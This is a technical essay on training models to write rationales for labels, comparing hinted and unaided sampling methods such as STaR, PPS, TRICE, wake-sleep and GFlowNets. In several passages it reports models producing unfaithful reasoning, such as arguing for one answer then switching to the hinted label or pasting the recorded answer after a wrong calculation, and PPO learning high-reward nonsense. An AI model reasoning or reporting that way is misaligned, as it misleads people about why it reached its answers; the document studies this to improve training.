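Weighting costs precision, since a few heavily weighted samples dominate the average. The *effective sample size* estimates how many exact draws the weighted sample is worth. As a fraction of the actual number, it is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight:

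$$\frac{0.55^2}{0.60(0.5)^2+0.10(2)^2+0.30(0.167)^2}=\frac{0.3025}{0.558}\approx 0.54$$

A hundred weighted hinted runs are therefore equivalent to about 54 exact draws. A hundred unaided runs would give 55, with no weights to compute, so the hint has no advantage in this case. If the judge matched the label only 5% of the time, with the same proportions among its matches, a hundred unaided runs would give five exact draws, while the weighted hinted runs would still be equivalent to about 54.

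Leaving out the weights changes the toy judge's reasons but not its verdict. A judge that fits the hinted texts completely will give the verdict A every time, as it would if it had fitted the posterior. But it will cite accuracy six times as often as length, compared with 1.5 times under the exact method, and it will give no reason 30% of the time. The annotator's label provides no evidence for either change. Later rounds won't undo these changes, because an unaided attempt now always succeeds on this case and STaR never goes back to the hint.

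### Why agreement with the label hardly filters hinted rationales

When the toy judge writes a rationale without seeing the label, it fails to reach the label in 45% of attempts. If the prompt includes the label as a hint, the model can copy it into the last line. The check then measures the probability of the label given the rationale *and the hint*, and that probability may be close to 1 whatever the rationale contains.

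In an example from Zelikman and colleagues, Billy has bought coffee and is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the question is where he might be. The recorded answer is the train station, which they find surprising. The model argued that people wait for flights at an airport but concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station," and the rationale passed the filter. The training data in these experiments included some hinted prompts, from which the model seems to have learned that the hint always gives the final answer.

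*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a similar failure in a setting closer to human preferences. The model is given a student's wrong answer to a mathematics problem and must reconstruct the reasoning behind it. In one case the model worked out the correct answer, 18, and then arbitrarily revised the computation to get the student's 36. In another it correctly reached 10, then subtracted something without justification to get 4. The paper calls this "correct-then-fudge". The model's reasoning reaches the student's answer, but in a way that a student is unlikely to have reasoned. A judge that finds B more accurate but is told that the annotator chose A could likewise argue for B and then switch to A without justification.

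If the hint only made the model copy the label, it wouldn't harm the posterior. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) finds that a hint raises the log-odds of the hinted answer by an amount that, on average, doesn't depend on how probable the answer was before, while the other answers keep roughly their relative probabilities. If a hint adds 4 to the log-odds, for example, the chance of matching the label goes from 0.55 to 0.985 in an easy case, and from 0.05 to 0.74 in a hard one. If the hint did this by multiplying the probability of every text that ends in A by one common factor, accuracy, length and silence would stay in the ratio 6 : 4 : 1, and the kept texts would still be exact posterior draws, obtained with a fraction of the compute.

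However, a regular shift in the answers doesn't imply a common factor for the rationales, and there is evidence against one. *Thought Branches* (2025) took rationales that a model had written under a hint on multiple-choice MMLU questions, and transplanted their sentences into a prompt without the hint. The model then gave the hinted answer more often. The effect usually grew gradually as the transplanted text got longer, with no single decisive sentence. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of direction, was also 30% less frequent in the hinted rationales. So the hint affects what the model brings up and whether it reconsiders, as well as its final answer. We should expect a preference judge shown the label A to write more about A's strengths and less about B's politeness.

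### Prompt posterior sampling

Lee, Kveton and colleagues skip the attempt without the label. In *prompt posterior sampling* (PPS), the developer shows the model the label for every case, keeps the rationale if the verdict matches the label, and fine-tunes the model on it with the label removed from the prompt. They describe STaR as rejection sampling limited to one run, followed by PPS if that run fails.

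For multiple-choice questions, the PPS prompt names the best answer and adds, "Your reasoning should explain and justify it." For human scores, it tells the model to evaluate the response as if its score were the recorded one. The model still sometimes gives a different score, so the filter is still needed to reject those rationales. The benefit is mostly higher yield, since almost every case can supply a rationale in a single run. In tests on human scores, PPS usually outperformed STaR.

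Despite its name, PPS does not necessarily sample from the posterior. It samples what the language model writes when the prompt includes the label, and the distribution of those samples need not match the posterior. In the Mars example, PPS samples only from the hinted proposal, with no importance weights to correct the error and no unaided draws to dilute it.

Lee, Kveton and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between training and use. During training the model writes its rationale from the case and the label, but a deployed judge has only the case. This problem is separate from the bias in the rationales. A rationale written with the label in view may be hard to produce without it, just as a proof with a clever first line is hard to find if you don't yet know where it is going.

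### What the hint buys

The case for hints is strongest when the model almost never succeeds without them. GPT-J, prompted with worked examples, added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, but reached 32% after one round of STaR with hints. With hints, the model learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without them it generally made little progress on longer sums until it did well on sums one digit shorter. A hinted attempt also adds only one run, whereas generating ten samples takes about ten times as long as generating one.

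The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where hinted rationales made up only 0.5% of the training data and accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%.

Addition also suits hinting because the worked examples fix the format of the calculation. There is essentially one valid way to write it out, and a mistake usually makes the total wrong. With only one correct rationale, the hint can do little to distort the proportions. When the label is a preference between two chatbot answers, many rationales lead to each label, so the hint can distort the proportions much more. It also saves few runs, because the model can already reach either label fairly often without it. Scores on a five- or seven-point scale lie somewhere in between. If the judge rarely matches a score, one hinted run can replace many unaided ones.

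Some hard cases in preference data are labelling mistakes. If the annotator of the Mars pair had clicked on B by accident, a competent judge would seldom choose B without seeing the label, so the filter would usually drop the case after a few runs. A judge shown the label will write a defence of B on the first try. It may praise B's polite opening, which some annotator might have cared about, and this defence would pass the check just as a real reason would.

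### How much harm do hinted rationales do?

Jungseob Lee and colleagues (2026; not the group behind PPS) used mathematics problems to isolate the effect of showing the model the answer, in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, write solutions to 935 problems under two prompts. The *blind* prompt contained only the problem, while the other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only solutions with correct final answers, used the same problems in both conditions, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

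| Test | Trained on blind solutions (%) | Trained on hinted solutions (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Olympiad-level problems (AIME 2024–2025) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on blind solutions left its score about the same, and training on hinted ones lowered it. The hinted solutions were shorter, but cutting the blind ones to the same length made no difference (95.0%).

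The damage came mostly from asking the model to justify the answer. When Jungseob Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt but switched to either of two neutral instructions, the loss on MATH-500 fell to about one point. The loss was 4.3 points when they told the model to derive the result first and state the answer only at the end. This bears directly on PPS, whose multiple-choice prompt asks the model to "explain and justify" the given answer. STaR's prompt looks milder because it only marks the answer "CORRECT".

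Much of the harm was traced to solutions that state the answer early. With the hint, 47% of solutions gave the final answer in the first fifth of the text, compared with 27% without it. Training on the early-answer group alone lowered accuracy to 64.2%. Deleting only the line where the answer first appears and retraining raised accuracy to 88.8%. The trained model also learned to state its answers early, even on problems without a hint.

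Jungseob Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to sampling from *P*(*c*|*q*,*a*), the distribution of a solution *c* given the question *q* and the answer *a*, when a deployed model has only the question. But the same notation also describes the blind solutions, which did no harm. They passed the same filter, so apart from the sampling settings they were draws from the true posterior given the correct answer, as in rejection sampling. The harm came from conditioning through the prompt, in particular a prompt that asked for a justification.

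STaR dilutes the effect by mixing hinted solutions with blind ones. Jungseob Lee and colleagues added hinted solutions only for the problems that the model had failed. These made up 45.8% of the data for Qwen3-8B, which scored 4.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on the blind solutions alone. For a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share was 27.6% and the drop was 1.5 points. In both cases, the harm from training on hinted solutions outweighed the benefit of covering more problems.

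These numbers may not carry over to preference judges. The penalty varied from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models, and it disappeared on two multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU the blind and hinted versions scored 54.8% and 54.0%, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the hinted version was slightly ahead, within noise. Jungseob Lee and colleagues explain that selecting an option on such tests takes little derivation. A preference verdict is also a choice between options, so hinted training may well leave a judge's accuracy intact, which would fit the good results of PPS on human scores. That accuracy would be little evidence about the judge's reasons, though, since the toy judge trained on hinted texts had perfect accuracy but gave its reasons in the wrong proportions.

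Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the hint influences the text of the rationale, using 10,000 queries from the chatbot comparison site LMArena. These queries are closer to preference data than olympiad problems are, although the hint is a complete response rather than a one-word verdict. One measure counts how many of the response's distinctive words appear in the rationale. Another compares the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the response in view, and a large drop in uncertainty when the response is shown means that it is influencing the rationale.

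Peng and colleagues found that telling the model to reason step by step and not reveal the answer until the end reduced the text's word overlap with the answer but made the text depend more on it. A two-stage prompt, in which the model first writes an abstract outline with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no values and then fills it in, lowered all their measures of dependence, even though the model could see the answer throughout. So if a hinted rationale doesn't mention the label until its last line, that is weak evidence that the label didn't shape it.

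## How do Markov chain and weighted samplers reduce the bias?

Drawing rationales with a hint is quick but introduces bias. Unaided sampling avoids that bias but can be slow. One remedy is to use a hinted rationale until an unaided one whose answer matches the label replaces it. Another is to keep drawing hinted rationales and weight them. A third, which takes more compute, is to train the sampler itself until its output follows the posterior.

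### TRICE line by line

Phan and colleagues chose the placeholder. Their algorithm, TRICE ("Tuning Rationales with Independence-Chain Expectation-maximization"), stores one rationale per labelled case and works like this:

1. For each case, the model writes a first rationale from a prompt that states the answer. The developer stores it.
2. The developer picks a small batch of cases.
3. For each case in the batch, the current model writes one new rationale without the hint, at temperature 1.
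4. If the new verdict matches the label, the new rationale replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
5. The developer computes ∇ log *p*(*z*|*x*) for each stored rationale that matches its label, averages these gradients and updates the model once.
6. The loop returns to step 2 with the updated model.

Unlike STaR, TRICE uses the hint only in step 1, so a hinted rationale never replaces an unaided one. It also draws a new rationale each time it visits a case instead of training repeatedly on a fixed set.

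### Where the replacement rule comes from

Step 4 looks like common sense, but it is also a special case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose normalising constant nobody can compute. The algorithm builds a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the previous one. Here the state is the stored rationale *z*. The algorithm draws a proposal *z̃* from some distribution *r* and moves to it with probability

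$$\alpha=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(\tilde z\mid x)\,p(y\mid \tilde z,x)\,/\,r(\tilde z)}{p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)\,/\,r(z)}\right\}$$

The numerator and denominator are both posterior probabilities without the constant *p*(*y*|*x*), which cancels. TRICE proposes from the prior, so *r*(*z*) = *p*(*z*|*x*), and the prior cancels as well:

$$\alpha=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y\mid\tilde z,x)}{p(y\mid z,x)}\right\}$$

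When the likelihood is either 0 or 1, α is 1 if the new rationale matches the label and 0 if only the stored one does. If neither matches, the ratio is 0/0, and TRICE keeps the stored rationale but leaves the example out of the update.

This rule preserves the posterior. Suppose the stored rationale is already a posterior draw. With probability *p*(*y*|*x*), a new match replaces it, and the new match is also a posterior draw. Otherwise, the stored rationale stays.

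The general formula also covers rationales that leave the verdict open, which are common in preference judgements. Suppose the empty rationale in the Mars example has no last line and leads to A half the time. If the memory holds "A is accurate" and the model proposes the empty rationale, the chain accepts it with probability 0.5. It always accepts the reverse move. In the long run, the chain moves from "A is accurate" to the empty rationale with probability 0.545 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.027 per step, and back with probability 0.091 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.027. These equal rates keep the distribution stable. To use this version, a developer has to read off the model's probability for the verdict instead of sampling a verdict.

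### How quickly the hint fades

Write *p* for *p*(*y*|*x*), and suppose that the model stays fixed and the hinted rationale matches the label. The hinted rationale survives a visit only if the unaided draw fails, so after *t* visits the stored text has the distribution

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)^t\bigr)\,p(z\mid x,y)+(1-p)^t\,q(z\mid x,y)$$

| Visits to the Mars case | Share still hinted | "A is accurate" | "A is longer" | No reason |
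|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.570 | 0.245 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.550 | 0.340 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.545 | 0.364 | 0.091 |

The row for one visit shows the mixture that STaR would produce if it sampled at temperature 1. With more visits, TRICE moves from this mixture towards the posterior, but STaR does not.

The hinted rationale for a hard case takes much longer to replace. At *p* = 0.02, it is still in place after 50 visits with probability 0.36. Phan and colleagues trained for 500 steps with 32 cases per batch on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, most with 150 training examples. With 150 examples, each case gets about 107 visits. If *p* stayed at 0.02, 12% of such cases would still have their original hinted rationale at the end of training.

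In practice *p* rises during training, which speeds up replacement. However, the formula only describes which text is in memory, not what the model has already learned from that text. At *p* = 0.02, the model trains on the hinted rationale about 50 times before the first replacement, and each update makes that rationale more likely. The first unaided match may well be a near copy of it. The chain then samples correctly from the current model's posterior, but the hint has already altered that posterior.

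This may help explain a result on the GSM8K word problems. Starting from hinted rationales slowed convergence and worsened results, so Phan and colleagues filled the memory with unaided rationales instead. They themselves suggest that an answer in the prompt sometimes encourages untrustworthy explanations. Whichever explanation is right, a hinted start is optional and seldom needed for two-way preference labels.

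### When the model changes faster than the chain

A stored rationale, like any reused one, comes from a slightly outdated posterior. Once the chain has run for a while, the rationale is on average (1 − *p*)/*p* visits old, which is less than one visit at *p* = 0.55 but 19 visits at *p* = 0.05. The GSM8K runs used batches of 128 from 7,473 problems, so each problem came up about once every 58 updates, and 19 visits took about 1,100 updates. If the judge has shifted in that time from citing accuracy and length in the ratio 6:4 to citing them 9:1, the stored rationales still have roughly the old ratio, and training on them pulls the model back towards it.

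Phan and colleagues expect this bias to be small if matches are frequent or the model changes slowly. Both become more likely as training goes on, because accuracy rises and developers usually lower the learning rate. The bias is largest for hard cases early in training, but rejection sampling on a small budget would drop most of those cases. TRICE keeps them in every batch, though it trains on older rationales.

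Each visit to a case requires one generated rationale and at most one gradient, plus storage for one text per case. Drawing four new rationales per visit with the same amount of computation would require cutting the batch to a quarter of its size.

### Learning from rationales that fail

A sampler can be right on average and still be noisy. Suppose the toy judge already picks A 95% of the time, with its reasons in the same proportions as before. It has almost nothing left to learn from the Mars pair, so the average gradient is close to zero. But on each visit the basic method still pushes the model hard towards whichever text is in memory, which may cite accuracy on one visit and length on the next. These pushes cancel only over many visits.

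TRICE reduces the noise with a *control variate*, a quantity that averages zero and rises and falls with the noise, so that subtracting it makes the estimate steadier without changing its mean. The unaided draws supply one, because

$$\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)=\nabla\sum_z p(z\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

If *z′* is the stored rationale after step 4 and *z̃* is the new draw, the gradient estimate becomes

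$$\nabla\log p(z'\mid x)-\beta\,\nabla\log p(\tilde z\mid x)$$

When the draw matches the label, *z′* and *z̃* are the same text, and the update is scaled by 1 − β. When the draw doesn't match, the update makes the stored rationale more likely and the failed one less likely. For example, if the memory holds "A is longer" and the judge writes "B is more polite", the model becomes more likely to cite length and less likely to cite politeness.

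The developer sets β to the share of other cases in the batch whose new draws matched. Leaving out the case itself keeps β independent of its own draw, which is necessary for the zero-average argument. When the model is accurate, β is close to 1, so matches hardly count and the rare failures count almost fully. Failures have little influence when the model is weak, because β is then close to 0.

The effect is easy to calculate for the toy judge's score for "A is accurate", if we assume that the memory already follows the posterior. With *v*₊ for the variance of the gradient among matching rationales and *v* for its variance among all unaided draws, Phan and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is

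$$(1-2\beta p)\,v_+ + \beta^2 v$$

At *p* = 0.55, *v*₊ is 0.248 and *v* is 0.210. The control variate with β = 0.55 reduces the variance from 0.248 to 0.161. For the judge that picks A 95% of the time, the variance falls from 0.248 to 0.026. In general, the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − *p*. Setting β = *p* is not quite optimal, but the extra variance this causes shrinks faster than the variance itself.

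The model can learn from failures because the gradients of all unaided draws average to zero. The average gradient of the matches therefore equals the average gradient of the failures multiplied by −(1 − *p*)/*p*. In the Mars example, failed texts have an average gradient of −0.3 for the accuracy score, and −0.3 × −0.45/0.55 is +0.245, the same as the direct calculation. Training on failures alone is possible in principle, but dividing by *p* magnifies the noise, and for a weak model the variance grows like 1/*p*².

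Failed rationales need gradients too, so the number of gradients per batch can double. On BIG-Bench Hard, Phan and colleagues computed all 64 gradients for each batch of 32 cases. On GSM8K, they sampled the gradients at random, favouring those with large weights, which kept the number at one per case.

The benefit would probably be smaller for preference labels. Phan and colleagues warn that the acceptance rate may never approach 1 when several outputs are reasonable. This applies to a judge trained on annotators who disagree with each other. Training will also sometimes lower the probability of a good rationale for B because the annotator happened to choose A.

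### Weights that favour short texts

The alternative is to keep the hinted draws and apply importance weights. *Reweighted wake-sleep*, which Bornschein and Bengio introduced in 2015, does this with a main model and a *guide*. The guide is given the label and writes several rationales for each case. Each rationale gets a weight proportional to *p*(*z*,*y*|*x*)/*q*(*z*|*x*,*y*), scaled so that the weights for each case add up to 1. The developer then trains both models on the weighted rationales. These better approximate the posterior, so training on them should improve the guide's proposals.

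Phan and colleagues tried this before settling on TRICE. In some runs the rationales became shorter and shorter until they were empty.

The toy example hides the reason, because it treats each rationale as a single choice. A language model writes token by token (a token is a word or part of one), so the weight of a rationale with *T* tokens is a product of *T* ratios:

$$w(z)\;\propto\;c(z,y)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})}{q(z_t\mid x,y,z_{<t})}$$

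When tokens are sampled from the guide, each ratio averages 1, but wherever the two models differ, its logarithm averages below 0 by their KL divergence at that token. If the divergence is 0.05 nats (natural-log units) per token, the typical weight is *e*⁻¹, or 0.37, for a 20-token rationale and *e*⁻⁶, or 0.0025, for a 120-token rationale. If the log-ratios follow a bell curve, only about 4% of the long rationales have a weight above 1, although a few very large weights keep the average at 1.

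Those few would appear and correct the balance with thousands of samples per case, but with a handful they usually don't, so the short text gets nearly all the weight. The guide then learns to write shorter texts, and the next round starts from that guide. The texts would stop getting shorter only if short rationales often failed the label check. They probably would on a word problem, but with two-way preferences an empty rationale still matches the label about half the time, so the check would protect a preference judge less.

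Careful initialisation and tuning sometimes prevented the collapse, but the guide then wrote almost exactly what the main model would have written without the answer, and added the correct answer at the end. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs. The guide calculated a profit of −$10,000 but then gave the recorded answer, $70,000.

Phan and colleagues measured the guide's divergence from the main model in one such run. It was about 0.61 nats up to the final-answer section and about 42.5 nats within it. The guide had learned almost nothing about which reasoning leads to the right answer.

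A weight should severely penalise a rationale into which the guide has pasted the answer. A divergence of 42.5 nats corresponds to a typical ratio of *e*⁻⁴²·⁵, less than one in a billion billion. But the weights for each case are scaled to add up to 1. If the guide pastes the answer into every sample, the scaling removes the penalty they share, and the developer trains on the least implausible of them. Weighting can only change how much each rationale the guide wrote counts in training.

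### Buying accuracy with more draws

One gentler way to use weights is to draw several hinted rationales and pick one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) uses this scheme for robots, where the label is a recorded action. One model learns both to explain the action in hindsight and to reason towards it in advance.

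Jankowiak and Phan (2024), in *Reparameterized Variational Rejection Sampling*, study a softer version of rejection. The sampler accepts a draw with probability σ(log *w* + *T*), where σ is the logistic function, *w* is the unscaled weight and *T* (here not a length) controls strictness. When *T* is very high, the sampler accepts everything, which leaves the proposal unchanged. As *T* falls, the accepted draws approach the posterior and the number of rejected draws grows without limit. They expect the best trade-off at 3 to 20 draws per accepted sample. The acceptance test carries over to text, but their method for training the proposal doesn't, because it needs continuous hidden variables.

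Applied to the hinted proposal for the Mars pair, the two schemes give:

| Treatment of hinted draws | "A is accurate" | "A is longer" | No reason | Draws per kept rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 1 |
| Weighted pick from two | 0.654 | 0.161 | 0.185 | 2 |
| Soft rejection, *T* = 0 | 0.646 | 0.215 | 0.138 | 3.2 |
| Soft rejection, *T* = −2 | 0.577 | 0.323 | 0.100 | 15.2 |
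| Exact posterior | 0.545 | 0.364 | 0.091 | |

Rejection sampling without the hint reaches the last row in 1.8 draws, so this method isn't worth using for an easy case. If the judge matched the label only 5% of the time, with the same proportions among its matches, exact sampling would take 20 draws and the 15-draw row would still take 15 (after an adjustment to *T*). That is only five fewer draws, and the answer is approximate. A hint is worth using only if it distorts the proportions less than this one does, or if matches are even rarer.

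### Training a sampler for the posterior

All of these methods repeat their search for every case. *Amortised* inference instead trains a sampler, which then produces a rationale in one run. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) does this with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which is trained to write each text with probability proportional to a reward. If the reward is *p*(*z*,*y*|*x*), the resulting distribution is the posterior.

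Random number generation illustrates how GFlowNet training differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. A language model asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 heavily favours some numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an equal reward for every valid number removes the invalid outputs but leaves the skew, because there is no gradient once all outputs earn the same reward. With GFlowNet training, the divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

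The objective avoids the unknown constant by comparing a text with shorter versions of itself. If probabilities are proportional to rewards, then for any two stopping points *i* < *j* in the same text, the ratio of the sampler's probabilities must equal the ratio of the rewards. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that the sampler writes the first *i* tokens and stops, and *R*ᵢ the reward for that text. The loss is

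$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\log\frac{q_j}{q_i}-\log\frac{R_j}{R_i}\right)^2$$

The training loss is zero for every text only when the sampler is exact. Training can use texts from any source that can produce every possible text, so Hu and colleagues mix texts from the current sampler, texts from a sharpened or flattened version of it, and stored texts from earlier.

In the test closest to human judgement, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model classified sentences from movie reviews as subjective or objective after writing a reason such as "This review expresses personal feelings." With 10 labelled examples, the GFlowNet version reached 71.4% accuracy by majority vote over 10 rationales, against 64.3% for direct fine-tuning on the labels. Fine-tuning the answering model on the sampled rationales, the M-step of EM, raised this to 75.2%. With 50 examples, the GFlowNet version was less accurate than direct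 fine-tuning (87.7% against 89.7%), but adding the M-step made the two about equal.

On arithmetic with a simple calculator, the GFlowNet model solved 95.2% of three-number problems, while PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, solved 30.6%. Hu and colleagues found that PPO had learned to write high-reward nonsense that didn't call the calculator properly. The reward came from the base model's probabilities, which did not distinguish good rationales from bad ones. A sampler that matches the whole distribution is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't concentrate on the highest-scoring text, but it will still produce bad rationales in proportion to their reward.

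They also expect TRICE-style chains to do poorly when a matching rationale is hard to find, because each chain searches separately, while a trained sampler can use what it learned from other cases. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their arithmetic runs started with 50 worked demonstrations in the store. They list exploration as an open problem.

The loss also takes a lot of computation for long texts. It uses a reward at every stopping point, so a 120-token rationale requires computing the label's probability after each of 121 prefixes. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025), which extends the approach to questions about images, calls this infeasible for chains of thousands of tokens.

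*BRiTE* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same target with standard reinforcement learning. The reward is log *p*(*z*,*y*|*x*) plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the sampler's output is. The average reward, including the bonus, equals the evidence lower bound, which is highest when the sampler matches the posterior. For the Mars pair, the posterior scores −0.60 and a sampler that always writes "A is accurate" scores −1.20. Without the entropy bonus, the posterior's score falls to −1.51, below the one-reason sampler's, which stays at −1.20. So if a developer sets the bonus too low, training pushes the sampler towards a single stock reason.

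BRiTE then fine-tunes the original model on the sampler's rationales. The baseline was rejection sampling, which drew 30 solutions per problem and kept one correct solution. BRiTE scored 0.8 to 5.0 points higher than this baseline across four models and two mathematics benchmarks. The gap was larger on MATH-500 with a newer Qwen base model, about 40,000 problems and an external answer checker, where BRiTE scored 76.9% and rejection sampling scored 54.3%.

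It is less clear that better posterior samples explain that lead. The sampler alone scored 79.1%, more than the model fine-tuned on its rationales, so on that benchmark reinforcement learning had produced the gain before the M-step began. Reinforcement learning also accounts for the extra compute, since each refit requires a full PPO or GRPO run first, and a second round added little.

The samplers in BRiTE and in the GFlowNet classification and arithmetic tests take only the case as input. That works when each question has one right answer. But if two annotators choose differently on the same pair, each choice has its own posterior, so the sampler also needs the label as an input to explain a particular annotator's choice, as in the GFlowNet experiments on filling in a missing sentence of a story.

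### Training with and without the answer in view

Recent methods put the label back into the prompt and train the same model both with and without it. *RAVR* (2025) optimises the evidence lower bound with an answer-conditioned version of the model as the proposal. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an answer-conditioned version to find short, correct solutions, then trains the unaided version to imitate them. The answer-conditioned distribution starts as a hinted proposal and approaches the posterior only as far as training succeeds, although both papers call it a posterior. That training can be unstable, so Zhou and colleagues fit their answer-conditioned model with the forward KL divergence.

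*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes the correction more explicitly. For each training sample, its method, CoVRL, randomly chooses a prompt with or without the answer. It scores the resulting rationale by the probability the model gives the reference answer after that rationale, so it needs no separate checker. The training target averages, token by token, the model's probabilities with and without the answer in the prompt. Importance ratios correct for drawing each sample from only one of the two prompts. A KL penalty keeps the target close to what the model would write without seeing the answer.

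The correction requires scoring each rationale twice, once under each prompt. CoVRL applies its ratios to single tokens and clips the large ones, which avoids the very large products of ratios that can arise in reweighted wake-sleep but makes the correction approximate. Its target is also a blend of the prior and the hinted proposal, and this blend is generally not the posterior.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.2% over nine benchmarks after CoVRL, compared with 47.9% for the best competing method and 37.8% before training. An even split between the prompts worked best. When 90% of the samples came from the unaided prompt, the rationales became shorter and the results worse. Wen and colleagues think that the reward was hard to improve, so training reduced the KL penalty instead. That penalty adds up over tokens, as the log-weights in wake-sleep do, so writing less is again the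 easy way to lower it.

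## Which sampler learns most from a fixed budget?

A sampler that follows the posterior closely can still be a poor choice if it uses up the compute before the model has learned much. Two groups have trained models with several of these samplers and compared the models' accuracy on held-out cases. In 2023, Phan and colleagues found that methods that train mostly on unaided draws were more accurate than STaR on reasoning problems with known answers. Lee and colleagues used human quality scores in the January 2026 revision of their paper and found that prompt posterior sampling (PPS), which shows the model the label every time, was the most accurate.

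### Reasoning problems with known answers

Phan and colleagues kept the weights of PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, fixed and trained a *soft prompt*, a short sequence of adjustable vectors placed before every question. They initialized the prompt by encoding a few worked examples, three for each BIG-Bench Hard task and five for GSM8K. In the *bootstrapped* version, the model also writes these examples. It answers random training questions, and the developer picks a few that it answered correctly.

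Rejection sampling made four unaided draws per case. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding. For BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy is averaged over the 27 tasks, and the rationale-based methods all had a bootstrapped start.

| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling, four draws | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE, basic | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8 | 74.7 |
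| Answers only, no rationales | 70.4 | 19.4 |

For comparison, the last row shows a soft prompt trained to produce the answer directly, without a rationale. It beat three of the four methods that train on rationales on BIG-Bench Hard, but did very poorly on GSM8K, since few people or models can solve a multi-step word problem without working through the steps.

TRICE differs from rejection sampling in two ways, and the BIG-Bench Hard results show the effect of each. Basic TRICE, which adds the Markov chain's stored rationale, scores 3.2 points higher than rejection sampling. Adding the control variate, which lets the model learn from failed rationales too, raises the score by another 5.0 points. Most of the 3.2-point lead comes from one task, recognising geometric shapes, where basic TRICE scored 99% and rejection sampling 48%. Over the other 26 tasks, the lead averages 1.4 points. So the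 Markov chain improved accuracy only a little here, and learning from failures improved it more. A developer could probably use failures with rejection sampling as well, since the control variate needs only unaided draws.

The full method, TRICE with the control variate, has a broader lead. It beat rejection sampling on 20 tasks, tied on two and lost on five. Much of that lead still comes from large gains on individual tasks. On "web of lies", a yes-or-no task where the model has to work out whether the last person in a chain of claims is telling the truth, it scored 99%, while STaR, rejection sampling and basic TRICE scored between 48% and 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

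That task, like preference data, has only two labels, and the results depended heavily on the starting examples. Both versions of TRICE reached 100% when they started with three worked examples from the benchmark instead of bootstrapped ones. The same change raised their scores from about 60% to about 90% on another yes-or-no task, about following directions. When half of all guesses pass the filter, it is a poor way to find good reasoning, so the developer may have to supply some at the start.

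### The result that contradicts the summary

Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperforms direct prompt tuning, STaR and rejection sampling on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. In their GSM8K table, however, rejection sampling scored 77.9% and TRICE with the control variate scored 74.7%. When the model wrote 40 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, rejection sampling's lead grew, with 87.0% against 82.3%.

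With 1,319 test problems, the gap in greedy accuracy is about two standard errors, and the majority-vote gap is more than three. Chance in the choice of test problems is therefore unlikely to explain the second gap, but neither figure accounts for random variation between training runs. The starting prompt may matter too. TRICE reached 77.7% and 86.6% when it started from worked examples in the GSM8K training set, practically level with rejection sampling. The comparison most favorable to TRICE is therefore a tie, though the table doesn't make it entirely clear which starting prompt rejection sampling used.

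Phan and colleagues also plot training accuracy on GSM8K, where both versions of TRICE reached high accuracy much faster than rejection sampling did. Both methods drew 128 rationales per step, or 640,000 over 5,000 steps. TRICE drew one rationale for each of 128 problems per step, while rejection sampling drew four for each of 32. TRICE therefore visited each problem about 86 times, compared with about 21 for rejection sampling.

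The comparison is also less fair because the learning rates differed. TRICE used 1.0, while Phan and colleagues used 0.1 for rejection sampling, which became unstable at 1.0 and did worse at 0.3 than at 0.1. A learning rate ten times smaller would by itself make the curve climb more slowly. Rejection sampling still won on this benchmark, but it lost on BIG-Bench Hard, where it had to use TRICE's initial learning rate of 1.0 with a quarter as many cases per batch. We can't tell from two benchmarks how much of the BIG-Bench Hard deficit the learning rate explains, but I would not read the 64.6% there as the limit of the method.

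The GSM8K results favour rejection sampling for a developer with a budget for the whole run, but someone who had to stop early would probably have done better with TRICE.

STaR performed worst of the samplers on both benchmarks. It failed to find a valid rationale for 8.4% of the training cases on BIG-Bench Hard and 19.8% on GSM8K, compared with under 2% for TRICE. Phan and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. By the end of training, STaR's loss on its kept rationales was below 0.01 on 19 of the 27 tasks, so the model could reproduce them almost word for word, and greedy decoding would produce the same texts in the next round.

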